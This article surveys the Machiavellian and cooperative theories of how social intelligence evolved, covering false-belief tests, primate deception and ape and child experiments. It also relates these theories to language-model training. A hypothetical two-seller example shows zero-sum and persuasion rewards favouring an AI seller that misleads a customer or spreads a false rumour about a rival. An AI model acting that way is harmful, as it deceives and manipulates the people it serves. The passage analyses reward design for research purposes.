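# Machiavellian and cooperative accounts of how social cognition evolved, and what they imply for training AI

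## What social cognition is and why its origins are compared with AI training

Social cognition is the set of abilities that an animal, a person or a machine uses to perceive, predict and respond to other agents. It includes telling faces apart and remembering who sided with whom in a fight. The most studied part is theory of mind, or mentalizing, which means attributing beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and using them to predict their behavior. Humans are better at this than any other species, and primatologists and psychologists have argued about why since the 1960s. Some hold that primates became clever by outwitting one another, while others hold that what sets humans apart grew out of working together.

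The dispute is relevant to artificial intelligence because developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on social tasks. They reward a model for beating an opponent, changing a listener's mind or succeeding together with a partner. These rewards resemble the pressures that, according to the two accounts, drove the evolution of social intelligence.

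### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* They said that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them makes it possible to predict behaviour.

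The standard test is a story about a boy, Maxi, who puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child being tested is asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. A child who answers "in the cupboard" has distinguished where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is, while one who answers "in the drawer" has given its actual location without accounting for what Maxi believes.

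Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the test in 1983. *Theory of Mind*, an entry in PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, reproduces their summary of the results. Wimmer and Perner told each child two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Bad memory does not explain the errors, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly could still recall the original hiding place about 80% of the time. Researchers have since repeated the experiment around the world. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, children everywhere move from consistently wrong answers to consistently right ones, typically before they start school, though they do so earlier in some places than in others.

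Wimmer and Perner then continued the story in two ways. In one version Maxi wants to tell a friend where the chocolate is, and the right answer is that he will send the friend to the cupboard, where he believes it is. In the other he wants to mislead a rival, and the right answer is that he will send the rival to the drawer, not knowing that the chocolate really is there. Children who had passed the first question answered correctly 85% of the time, whatever their age. Once they could represent Maxi's belief, they could work out how he would help and how he would deceive.

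That result shows why passing a false-belief test is evidence of a capability, which is what a system can do, and not of a disposition, which is what it tends to do when it has a choice. A child who knows where Maxi will look could use that knowledge to trick him or to spare him a wasted search, and the test doesn't measure which the child would prefer. Differences outside the laboratory also support this distinction. According to OECS, the age at which children come to understand false beliefs affects their friendships as well as their lying and their strategies for persuading people. To learn about disposition, a researcher has to give the child, ape or program a real choice between uses of the skill and watch what it does.

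### Two accounts of where the skill came from

Until about 1980, most scientists thought intelligence evolved to solve physical problems such as finding food, remembering safe places and making tools, and that complex societies were a by-product. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, traces how opinion shifted. In 1966 Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs in the wild, noted that they lived in highly social groups although they seemed inept with objects. She suggested that social life came first and intelligence followed from it.

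Ten years later, Humphrey (1976) supplied a mechanism in *The social function of intellect*. Humphrey had watched apes and monkeys solve hard problems in laboratories and found that their social lives, but not their foraging, called for such abilities. Humphrey compared social life to chess, where the other player reacts, so each move has to allow for several possible replies and memorised facts are not enough. Because an animal's opponents belong to its own breeding community, any heritable trait that helps it outwit them will spread, and the next generation will face cleverer opponents. Humphrey called this a ratchet. Humphrey also argued that the chief role of creative intellect is to keep society together, a point that the chess comparison tends to obscure.

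Frans de Waal introduced Machiavelli's name in 1982, when he quoted the Florentine political writer to explain how chimpanzees make and break alliances. In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected the main papers in a book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, whose title became the label for the idea.

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is the view that primate intelligence evolved mainly to handle the strategic demands of group life. The narrow form of the hypothesis covers only outwitting rivals. Byrne defends a broader form that includes friendship, reconciliation and mutual aid as well as deception, as long as the behavior ultimately benefits the individual or its kin. The hypothesis is often confused with the personality trait of Machiavellianism, a cold readiness to manipulate people, but the two are unrelated.

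The rival account took its present shape in 2005, when Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues argued in *Understanding and sharing intentions* that humans differ from other apes in shared intentionality. This is the capacity and motivation to form joint goals and joint attention with a partner, each aware that the other shares them. They proposed that at some point individuals who collaborated well began to have more offspring than those who did not, and that selection then favoured both skill at reading intentions and the wish to share them.

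The two accounts overlap more than their names suggest. Tomasello and colleagues present theirs as a supplement to the Machiavellian one. Two years later, in *Cooperation and human cognition*, Moll and Tomasello argued that competition drove the evolution of primate cognition in general, while cooperation drove what is unique to humans. The 2017 review *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* disputes this division because monkey and ape groups also depend on cooperation.

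Both accounts address motives. Tomasello and colleagues treat motive as central, arguing that great apes understand that others have goals but lack the human urge to share goals and experiences. Byrne argues that behaviour with selfish benefits over evolutionary time may still be altruistic in the moment. A monkey that grooms an ally, for example, may simply like the ally. Selection acted on the offspring that resulted, so the motive behind a behaviour need not match the pressure that favoured it.

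### How developers make a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually build it in three stages, though they often mix and repeat them.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. The text includes novels, court records, sales advice and quarrels on internet forums. Predicting the next line of a quarrel is easier for a system that keeps track of what each person knows and wants. A model can therefore acquire considerable social skill, and be exposed to a wide range of human motives, before anyone rewards it for a social result.

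The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model on them, again by predicting the next token. This trains the model to answer questions, whereas a model that has only been pretrained might follow a question with more questions, as in a list on a web page.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, or plays out a whole game or conversation, and a scoring rule assigns each attempt a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make attempts with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable, which raises the average reward over many rounds. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether the model won the game, from a person's rating, or from a second model trained to imitate such ratings. If the other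 player in the game is a copy of the model, the method is called self-play.

Pretraining makes false-belief tests harder to interpret in a model than in a child. The Maxi story and its correct answer appear widely online, so both are probably in a model's training data, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two attempts to get round this. For Michal Kosinski's study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved about as many as a six-year-old does. Tomer Ullman instead made small changes to familiar stories so that the character no longer held a false belief. In one original story, someone is misled by a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"; in the altered version, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, a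 slightly older model, passed the original stories but often failed the altered ones. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the wider literature, with models scoring well on the classic tests but proving brittle when the format changes.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. But the distinction between capability and disposition applies to any model, whatever its score.

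### Three rewards, two sellers and a customer

Suppose two AI systems, seller A and seller B, each have one bicycle to sell. A customer wants a bicycle for a hilly ride to work. B's bicycle has gears and would suit her better than A's, which has none. A sale is worth 100 to whichever seller makes it. Buying B's bicycle would leave the customer better off by 60 after paying for it, while buying A's would leave her worse off by 20. She initially believes there is a 0.3 probability that A's bicycle is the better one for her.

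A's developer could train it on any of three rewards.

- Zero-sum reward = A's payoff − B's payoff. If B's developer uses the mirror image of this rule, the two rewards always add up to zero, and one seller's gain is the other's loss.
- Persuasion reward = the customer's final belief − her initial belief. The belief here is the probability she gives to A's bicycle being the better one. Rewards for moving a listener's choice or winning a user's approval belong to the same family.
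- Cooperative reward = A's payoff + B's payoff + the customer's payoff.

The table applies each formula to three things that A might do, with invented figures for the customer's final belief.

| What seller A does | Zero-sum | Persuasion | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks her into the bicycle without gears | 100 − 0 = 100 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 100 + 0 − 20 = 80 |
| Tells her the truth and sends her to B | 0 − 100 = −100 | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 | 0 + 100 + 60 = 160 |
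| Spreads a false rumour about B, after which she buys nothing | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

Under the zero-sum reward, the rumour is worth more than honest advice because B loses a sale, even though A doesn't gain one. The persuasion reward ranks the three acts in the same order, but it depends only on the customer's opinion, not on money or on B. Honest advice is A's best move only under the cooperative reward.

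The first two formulas do not reward dishonesty itself. If the customer's route were flat and A's bicycle the right one, A could win the sale and raise her belief by telling the truth. All three are outcome rewards, which depend only on the result and not on how A reached it. The cooperative formula would therefore give the same reward for a lie that steered her to B as for honest advice that did so.

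Much also depends on whose payoffs are summed. If the sum includes the customer's, the price makes no difference, because a seller gains whatever she loses from a higher price. If the sum leaves hers out, the two sellers do best by agreeing to overcharge her. Game theorists call the market as a whole a mixed-motive game, in which interests partly overlap. Training everyone on the sum of all their payoffs would turn it into a common-interest game, in which all players want the same outcome.

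A does better under each of these rewards if it can infer what the customer believes and what would change her mind. All three could therefore strengthen theory of mind as a capability, while reinforcing different uses of it.

Some researchers already draw on the evolutionary literature when they design artificial agents. *The SocialAI school*, published in 2024, takes Tomasello's theory of shared intentionality as one of its foundations. The comparison with evolution can cover motives as well as skills. If the pressure that built a social skill also shaped the motives that came with it, the choice of reward may affect a model's character as well as its competence. A model that learnt to read people by beating them might go on to treat a user as an opponent in a task that is not a contest, and one that learnt by helping a partner might go on helping. Researchers call this transfer. It may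 also fail to happen, and the model may learn only to bargain hard in bargaining games. The analogy with evolution is loose, if only because a language model has absorbed so much human writing before its first reward. But developers can train two copies of one model on different rewards and compare what the copies do afterwards, whereas primatologists cannot rerun human evolution under different pressures.

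## The case that social intelligence evolved for outwitting rivals

The Machiavellian account began as an attempt to explain why monkeys and apes could solve laboratory problems far harder than anything they seemed to face in the wild, given that natural selection tends to remove abilities animals do not use. Humphrey spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa and thought they led by far the simplest lives of any animal in the forest, with abundant food and few predators. Feeding seemed to require knowledge more than reasoning, even when it involved tools. Chimpanzees learn to use tools by trial and error or by copying one another. When the primatologist Geza Teleki tried to fish for termites, he could not work out beforehand which probe would be best, and he did better by imitating an experienced chimpanzee.

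### Humphrey's argument

Dealing with companions takes far more reasoning, as Humphrey's comparison with chess suggests. If a monkey and its rival take turns, with three options at each move, looking four moves ahead means comparing 81 sequences. The monkey's evidence is also poor, because moods and alliances change, sometimes in response to what it has just done.

In Humphrey's account, primate groups became this complicated in two stages. First, selection favoured long childhoods and groups that kept their older members, because young primates learn from their elders what to eat and how to get it. This stage had little to do with cunning, but it produced groups of infants, siblings, grandparents and unrelated adults, many of whom want the same scarce food or mates. An individual in such a group does best if it can get the better of its companions without breaking up the group, which it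 needs. The second stage is Humphrey's ratchet, in which individuals face ever cleverer opponents.

Humphrey expected the ratchet to stop eventually, most likely because social disputes would take up too much time. An animal that spends the whole morning on them has to gather food twice as efficiently in the afternoon. Humphrey also thought the chess comparison was incomplete, because a good chess player wants only to win, whereas social animals often show what he called sympathy, a tendency to identify with a partner and adopt some of the partner's goals. He considered sympathy a probable adaptation in its own right, but conceded that nobody had yet thought through its role.

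### The arms race step by step

In the 1980s Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne looked for signs of this contest in wild primates. They concentrated on tactical deception, which means using a normally honest signal or act in a way that misleads another individual to one's own advantage. *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) includes a case involving a young baboon called PA. An adult female was feeding where the turf had been loosened. PA approached and screamed, although the female had made no threat. The group's adult male ran towards them, as he would if a youngster were under attack, and the female retreated, leaving the food to PA. The same thing happened twice more within about seven minutes.

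An arms race could grow out of such incidents as follows.

1. Adults gain from answering screams, because most screams come from youngsters in real trouble.
2. A youngster that screams without being attacked gets extra food. If quick learners discover the trick sooner and leave more offspring as a result, quick learning spreads.
3. False screams become common. Adults that respond to all of them waste effort, so those that first check for signs of an attack now do better.
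4. Crude false screams stop working. The youngsters that still profit are those that scream only when a helper can hear them but cannot see what happened.
5. Adults now gain from remembering who has fooled them before, or from working out what a youngster wants. That raises the standard for deceivers again.

PA, a young baboon, had reached the fourth step. In all three incidents of this kind that Whiten and Byrne recorded, PA screamed only when potential helpers were nearby but out of sight. Their observations cannot show that earlier baboons went through the first three steps.

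The ability to learn tricks spreads in this process, rather than the tricks themselves. Byrne points out that deceptive tactics differ between individuals of the same species, which makes a genetic programme for each tactic unlikely. Most can be explained as lucky accidents that an animal noticed and repeated. To benefit from such accidents, the animal needs a good memory for who is related to whom and the ability to learn from very few trials, but it doesn't need any idea of what its victim believes.

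The race can also stall. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a paper on wild capuchin monkeys, explains why animals may go on answering a signal that is usually false. Suppose fleeing from an alarm call does a monkey 1 unit of harm, in lost feeding, and ignoring a real leopard does it 50. Fleeing every alarm is then no worse than ignoring them all, as long as at least one in 50 is real. Low-ranking capuchins exploit this. When Brandon Wheeler put bananas on feeding platforms, subordinates gave nearly all the false alarms, and they ate while the dominant monkeys fled. Cleverer listeners evolve only if being fooled does enough harm and a cleverer listener could tell false signals from real ones.

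### What the field records contain

Deception among animals that know one another well has to be rare, because companions stop believing a habitual liar. A researcher may see it only a few times in a career. Whiten and Byrne therefore wrote to 115 primatologists asking for examples. They kept all 75 records they received, including doubtful ones, and added a few cases already in print. They sorted them all into 13 kinds of deception, from hiding an object to diverting an attacker towards a bystander.

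Some of the records suggest that an animal was paying close attention to what another could see. A female hamadryas baboon spent 20 minutes shifting about two metres, without standing up, until a rock hid her hands and face from the male who led her group. There she groomed a younger male, which leaders often do not tolerate. The leader could still see her back and tail. A rule such as "move until I can't see him" would not have put her there, so she appears to have taken his line of sight into account.

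In another record, a chimpanzee was alone in a feeding area when a box of bananas opened. When a second chimpanzee came into view, the first closed the box, walked away and sat down as if nothing had happened. The second left, hid behind a tree and watched. When the first returned to the box, the second came out and took the bananas. Whiten and Byrne count this as counterdeception, the kind of response an arms race should produce. All their cases of counterdeception came from captive chimpanzees or from wild ones that researchers were feeding.

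The catalogue is weak evidence about which species deceive most. It included chimpanzee examples of nine of the 13 kinds, gorilla examples of two, and no examples from lemurs or their relatives. But only three people who studied lemurs or their relatives had replied, and researchers had watched the chimpanzees unusually closely. Byrne and Whiten later enlarged the catalogue and adjusted for how much researchers had studied each group of species. According to *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, baboons and especially chimpanzees still showed disproportionately high levels of deception, and lemurs and their relatives still showed none.

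Critics also objected to the use of anecdotes. In a commentary printed with the 1988 paper, the psychologist Nicholas Thompson argued that nobody can call an act deceptive without a systematic description of how the species normally behaves, which an anecdote does not provide. Whiten and Byrne replied that their informants knew that normal behaviour well. They agreed that no single observation was conclusive, and trusted tactics that several observers had reported independently. They also conceded that most records clearly showed deceit but did not clearly show mind-reading.

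### Brain size and rates of deception

Byrne and Nadia Corp used the catalogue to test whether social competition enlarged primate brains. If it did, species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain and the main source of the growth in monkey and ape brains, should deceive more often. They compared 18 species and reported in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004) that this was so, after correcting for how much observers had studied each one. The size of the rest of the brain had no significant effect.

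Group size did not predict how often primates deceive one another. This is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, since a larger group offers more companions to outwit and to guard against. Byrne and Corp suggest that the neocortex limits how well animals learn in social settings, and that deception depends on such learning. If so, the rate of deception is a measure of social skill in general. Byrne said at the time that a measure of cooperative skill would probably have given a similar result.

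Nine years later, McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, brought cooperation into the comparison. They started with a model of three kinds of individual. Conditional cooperators pay a cost *c* to give a partner a benefit *b*, but try to help only partners who help in return. Honest defectors never help. Tactical deceivers never help either, but pay a smaller cost *d* to hide the fact. Cooperators mistakenly help known defectors in a share *s* of encounters, and a deceiver's disguise works with probability *q*. In a population of cooperators, the average payoffs per encounter are then:

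- cooperator: *b* − *c*
- lone deceiver: *b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d*
- lone honest defector: *bs*

If *b* is 1.5, *c* is 0.5, *s* is 0.2, *q* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.1, the cooperator earns 1.0, the deceiver 1.16 and the honest defector 0.3. Cooperators' vigilance therefore keeps out honest defectors but not deceivers. If disguises keep working equally well, deceivers replace cooperators, honest defectors then replace deceivers, and cooperation collapses. Deceivers and cooperators can coexist if cooperators get better at spotting deceit as it becomes more common.

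The model implies that species with more forms of cooperation should have more deception. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 species, using an updated version of the same catalogue. They gave each species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young. Among free-ranging animals, each extra point was associated with an increase of 0.96 in the logarithm of the deception rate (standard error 0.34), after controlling for neocortex size and research effort. Neocortex size had no significant effect once the analysis included cooperativeness.

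This does not overturn the earlier finding, because 24 species are too few to separate two traits that may well have evolved together. McNally and Jackson also warn that the data on deception are almost entirely anecdotal and that scoring cooperation as present or absent is crude. But their result counts against treating deceit and cooperation as alternatives, since animals that rely on one another's help have more to gain by cheating.

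### Chimpanzees competing for food

Experiments avoid the problem of anecdotes, but for years they made chimpanzees look poor at reading minds. In one well-known series, chimpanzees begged for food as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from a person who could see them. Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues suspected that the task was at fault, because wild chimpanzees constantly compete for food but are seldom offered it.

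In experiments published in 2000, the team put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a central area. The area held two pieces of food, one in the open and one behind a barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. A dominant chimpanzee normally takes any food it can see. The subordinates went for the hidden piece more often. In some trials the team released the subordinate slightly early, so that it had to choose before the dominant moved and couldn't simply be reacting to where its rival went. The preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent, so that it blocked the dominant's path but not its view.

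The second set of experiments, in 2001, tested whether chimpanzees keep track of what a rival has seen. An experimenter hid food behind one of two barriers while the subordinate watched. On some trials the dominant watched too. On others it saw nothing, or it saw where the food was first hidden but not that it was later moved behind the other barrier. Subordinates approached the food more often when the dominant did not know where it was. They also got more food when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched the hiding with one that had not, so they had evidently kept track of which rival had seen what.

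These are the strongest results for the view that apes use mind-reading against rivals, but researchers have disputed them. Daniel Povinelli's group repeated the first experiment and did not find the preference. Juliane Bräuer, Call and Tomasello later found it again when the two pieces of food were far enough apart, and suggested that in a cramped arena the chimpanzees simply race for the food. Povinelli has also argued that a subordinate could rely on a rule about behaviour, such as avoiding food that a dominant has been facing. Each new control makes such a rule less plausible, because it would have to cover transparent barriers, moved food and substituted rivals. The experiments do not show that chimpanzees understand false beliefs, because a subordinate could succeed by telling whether a rival knows where the food is.

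Hare and Tomasello compared competition and cooperation directly in 2004. In one task, food was hidden in one of two containers, and either a helper pointed to the right one or a competitor tried to reach it but couldn't. The two gestures looked much alike. Chimpanzees were good at using the competitor's reach to find the food but made little use of the helper's pointing. They also did better when competing in a second task, where they had to learn which location held food.

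The result shows which situations bring out a chimpanzee's skill today. It is weaker evidence about the evolutionary pressure that produced the skill, because a chimpanzee may ignore pointing only because it does not expect anyone to tell it where food is. Tomasello does not apply such findings to what is distinctive in humans.

### Whether deceit is the right emphasis

Louise Barrett and Peter Henzi, who study wild monkeys, argued in 2005 that the Machiavellian hypothesis gives a lopsided picture of primate life because it overemphasises exploitation and deception and neglects tolerance and the everyday coordination of behaviour. Field records give this view some support. In 27 years of watching Japanese macaques, one contributor to Whiten and Byrne's survey saw them escape trouble by turning on a bystander just over 50 times, or about twice a year.

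Defenders answer that the critics have attacked only the narrow reading. Byrne describes success in a primate group as a balance between cooperation and competition, and Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018), in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On*, call the purely competitive reading a common misconception. But the founders encouraged that reading. As Hopper and colleagues note, Byrne and Whiten wrote in 1988 that deception was "a particularly sensitive yardstick" of Machiavellian intelligence.

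Much of the evidence that primates need social knowledge fits the broad reading better. When a high-ranking monkey attacks another's relative, the victim's family may take revenge on a lower-ranking relative of the attacker, which requires knowing who belongs to which family. When field researchers played recorded calls that simulated a fight, the listeners' reactions showed that monkeys also learn about relationships by eavesdropping. The broad reading is harder to test, though, because evidence of almost any social skill can count in its favour.

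In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Robin Dunbar and Susanne Shultz raise a different objection to the narrow reading. If companions mainly steal from and deceive one another, it is unclear why any animal would stay in a close-knit group, since a loose herd would offer just as many victims. Antelope and deer gather in herds on rich pasture, yet they have not developed Machiavellian habits or large brains. Dunbar and Shultz think deceit is more likely a consequence of group life than the reason for it.

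The social brain hypothesis holds that primates evolved large brains to maintain stable, bonded groups, and that such groups exist mainly to protect against predators. Staying together is hard because animals with different needs have to feed, rest and travel at the same time, which often means giving up what they would rather do. Social bonds also have lifetime benefits, since female baboons with more social partners live longer and have more offspring. In this account, individuals need to manage rivals to keep together a group that benefits all its members.

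### Diet and the social brain

For two decades, the main evidence for all the social theories was that primate species living in larger groups tend to have larger brains, and especially a larger neocortex. In 2017 Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham tested this correlation with data on more than 140 species, far more than earlier studies had used. Diet predicted brain size relative to body size better than any of their measures of social life. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25% larger than leaf-eaters of the same body weight. Fruit supplies more energy than leaves, and because it is scattered and ripens at different times, finding it may take more memory and planning. Hopper and colleagues report that Lauren Powell and colleagues also questioned the link with group size that year, finding that brain size was correlated with diet, activity and the size of the area a species ranges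 over.

Byrne replies that relative brain size is the wrong measure of intelligence. A brain's power should depend on how many neurons it has and how they are connected, as a computer's depends on its components. Two species can have the same ratio of brain to body while the larger one has far more neurons to spare. The ratio instead measures the brain's energy burden on the body, because brain tissue uses energy constantly and a small body has less to supply. On this view, DeCasien and colleagues identified which species can sustain a large brain, and diet would affect that whatever the brain was for.

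Dunbar and Shultz make a similar distinction between a cause and a constraint. A species cannot grow a larger brain without a richer diet, but the diet does not explain why a larger brain was worth having. They support this with a path analysis, which tests which chain of causes best fits a set of correlations. The best-fitting chain ran from the risk of predators to larger groups, then to the mental skills that groups demand, and finally to a larger neocortex. Better foraging supplied the extra energy needed. They also warn against fitting one line to all primates. Species fall into several bands in which brain size rises with group size at the same rate but from different starting points, so a single line understates the relationship.

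These replies make the social explanation defensible but don't settle the matter. The two camps disagree about the data as well as their meaning, since Dunbar and Shultz cite analyses that find no relationship between fruit-eating and brain size after controlling for group size. Path analysis also depends on which variables researchers include, and it cannot establish causes as an experiment can. The replies also give little support to the narrower claim that social intelligence evolved for outwitting rivals, because the social brain hypothesis treats group cohesion as the main factor.

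Testing animals directly avoids using brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 lemurs from six species. The social task measured whether a lemur would choose food that a human competitor was not watching. Species that live in larger groups did better on this task, but not on a nonsocial one. Byrne cites similar evidence from a single species, the Australian magpie, in which birds from larger groups learn better and better learners reproduce more successfully.

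Mind-reading fits the hypothesis less well. Researchers have found evidence of it in all the great apes and in some crows and parrots. Yet several kinds of monkey live in larger groups than any ape, and crows and parrots mostly live in pairs. Some researchers have proposed that the real challenge is living in groups that keep splitting up and rejoining, as chimpanzees do. But spider monkeys live that way and have shown no sign of reading minds, while gorillas live in stable groups and seem as capable as other apes. Byrne accepts that group size does not predict which species can read minds, and observes that technical skill in obtaining and preparing food sets great apes apart from monkeys. He suggests that apes learn such skills by breaking the actions they watch into organised sequences, and that the same ability lets them follow what others are doing and pass non-verbal tests of theory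 of mind.

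## The case that human social cognition evolved for cooperation

Great apes can tell what a rival has seen and what another animal is trying to do, yet they have no languages, schools or governments. In the 1990s Michael Tomasello thought that humans had these things because they alone understood other people's intentions. Later experiments, including the food-competition experiments he helped to run, showed that apes understand a good deal about goals and perception, so understanding intentions could not by itself explain the difference. In 2005 Tomasello and colleagues proposed that humans also have shared intentionality.

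Moll and Tomasello call their version the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Vygotsky argued that children's thinking develops through interaction with other people and through the use of shared tools and symbols, and he wrote almost nothing about competition. Moll and Tomasello see no conflict with Humphrey, who was explaining monkeys and apes, while Vygotsky was explaining how children learn through collaboration, communication and teaching.

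Accumulated culture made humans collectively clever, but that does not explain how they became such cultural animals in the first place. MacLean (2016) treats these as separate questions, and Tomasello's theory is an answer to the second.

### Carrying a table together

Suppose Ana and Ben are moving a heavy table into the next room. They share a goal if each wants the two of them to move it together and each knows that the other wants this too. It is not enough that each wants the table there, since two thieves may want the same table without sharing a goal.

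They also need to divide the work. Ana steers because Ben is walking backwards and cannot see the doorway. Each has both jobs in mind, so they could swap ends halfway, and Ana stops to help when Ben's grip slips. When she nods at the door frame, he takes it as a warning, because both are paying attention to the table's path and each knows the other is. If she walked off, he would expect an explanation.

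The example follows three conditions that Tomasello and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The partners respond to each other, they share a goal that "we" do something, and they coordinate their plans well enough to reverse roles or help each other. A group can look coordinated without meeting all three. When chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast hunt monkeys, one drives the prey, others block its escape and another lies in ambush. Christophe Boesch, who studied them for years, describes this as teamwork with assigned roles. Moll and Tomasello think each chimpanzee more likely takes the best position still open and hopes to catch the monkey itself. Because the same movements fit both descriptions, researchers have turned to experiments.

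In one study, Kristin Liebal and colleagues had 18-month-old infants tidy up toys with an adult, who then pointed to a ring. The infants put it in the basket. Infants who had been stacking rings with the adult instead added it to the stack. When an adult who had not been tidying up came in and pointed, the infants did not put the ring away. They interpreted the gesture based on what they had been doing with the person who pointed.

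Moll and Tomasello argue that such episodes also teach children to read minds. To grasp that someone sees a thing differently, a child must first grasp that both of them are looking at the same thing. Infants of 14 and 18 months could tell which of three toys was new to an adult if they had explored the other two with her, but not if they had only watched her explore them alone. Later, children learn from repeated misunderstandings and requests for clarification that other people know different things, which prepares them to understand false beliefs. Moll and Tomasello thought only humans had this understanding, but later experiments with apes have put that in doubt. Their developmental claim could still hold, but the infant experiments show only that sharing attention helps infants keep track of what an adult has experienced, not that it is the only way to learn about minds.

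### Why foragers needed good partners

An evolutionary account must also explain why individuals who shared goals had more offspring. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, propose that early humans came to depend on partners for food. They start from the stag hunt rather than the usual prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, each of two hunters can catch a hare alone, but a stag is worth far more and takes both of them to catch. Neither gains by deserting a partner who goes for the stag, but a hunter who gives up a hare gets nothing if the other doesn't come.

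Chimpanzees are optimistic that a partner will cooperate. Experimenters gave pairs of chimpanzees a modest food, then offered a better one that took two to obtain. Although they would lose the first food by leaving it, the chimpanzees went for the better one about 90% of the time when a partner was present, and they hardly ever checked on the partner or signalled first. This optimism works for an animal that lives mainly on fruit and loses little when a hunt fails. Tomasello and colleagues think it stopped working for humans as they moved from scavenging carcasses, perhaps 2 million years ago, to hunting and gathering in small parties. In their view, once a failed hunt could mean going hungry, humans did better by agreeing on a plan beforehand, and those who could communicate and keep to an agreement made better partners.

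Partner choice also penalized cheating. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag worth 10, while a hare is worth 2. Over ten hunts, a hunter who always shares stags equally gets 50. One who takes 9 from the first stag, and then has to hunt hares alone because everyone avoids him, gets 9 + (9 × 2) = 27. The penalty disappears if the greedy hunter can always find a partner who has not heard about the earlier thefts, because ten of them would bring in 90. The argument is therefore strongest for small groups where people know one another and can refuse to hunt with someone. Hunting in pairs or trios also gives people little chance to idle, because the hunt fails if anyone holds back.

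Dependence on partners can also favour helping them outside the hunt. Tomasello and colleagues borrow a rule from the biologist Gilbert Roberts, by which helping pays when

*sB* > *C*

Here *B* is the benefit of the help, *C* is what the helper loses by giving it, and *s* is the helper's stake in the other individual's welfare. If a meal is worth 10 to a hungry partner and the giver loses 3 by sharing it, the giver benefits overall when the stake is above 0.3. The rule has the same form as the one biologists use for helping relatives, with dependence in place of kinship, and it does not require the partner to return the favour. The helper benefits when the partner joins the next hunt, which the partner wants to do anyway. Tomasello and colleagues concede that a helper would still prefer somebody else to provide the meal.

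Later, beginning about 150,000 years ago, competition between larger groups extended these habits to whole communities. People had to work with strangers from their own group, and they relied on shared customs, norms and institutions to do it. The cooperative account therefore also includes competition, but mainly between groups.

There is no fossil evidence of whom early humans refused to hunt with, so Tomasello and colleagues use living apes as a rough guide to the common ancestor and young children as a guide to what is distinctively human. Present-day hunter-gatherers also don't match the theory closely, since much of their foraging is only loosely collaborative. Tomasello and colleagues attribute this to spears and bows, which let one person do what once took several.

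### Apes and children on the same tasks

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the largest of the comparisons, which gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Most of the apes were young and lived in African and Indonesian sanctuaries. Some tasks tested understanding of the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved or choosing a suitable tool. Others tested social learning, communication, and following another's gaze or intentions. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task.

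| Average share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children were ahead only on the social tasks, and the chimpanzees did better on some physical ones, including using a stick to fetch a reward. This is good evidence that human social skills develop early and are not a by-product of general cleverness. It is weaker evidence that they evolved for cooperation, because a child could use the same skills to compete. The children also had two advantages. A human ran every test, so the apes had to read a member of another species, and the children had been talking for about a year.

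A smaller experiment came closer to testing for joint goals. In 2006 Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello gave four activities to three young human-raised chimpanzees, and similar activities to children of 18 and 24 months. Two were problems that required a partner, such as getting food out of a device. The others were games with no prize, such as bouncing a ball on a small trampoline that two players had to hold. The chimpanzees coordinated well on the problems but ignored the games. When the adult partner suddenly stopped taking part, every child tried at least once to bring the adult back, some by pulling an arm. No chimpanzee did, even when food was at stake. Moll and Tomasello conclude that the chimpanzees had never formed a joint goal. But the study tested only three chimpanzees, and their partner was human, so the result may reflect those individuals or their history with people.

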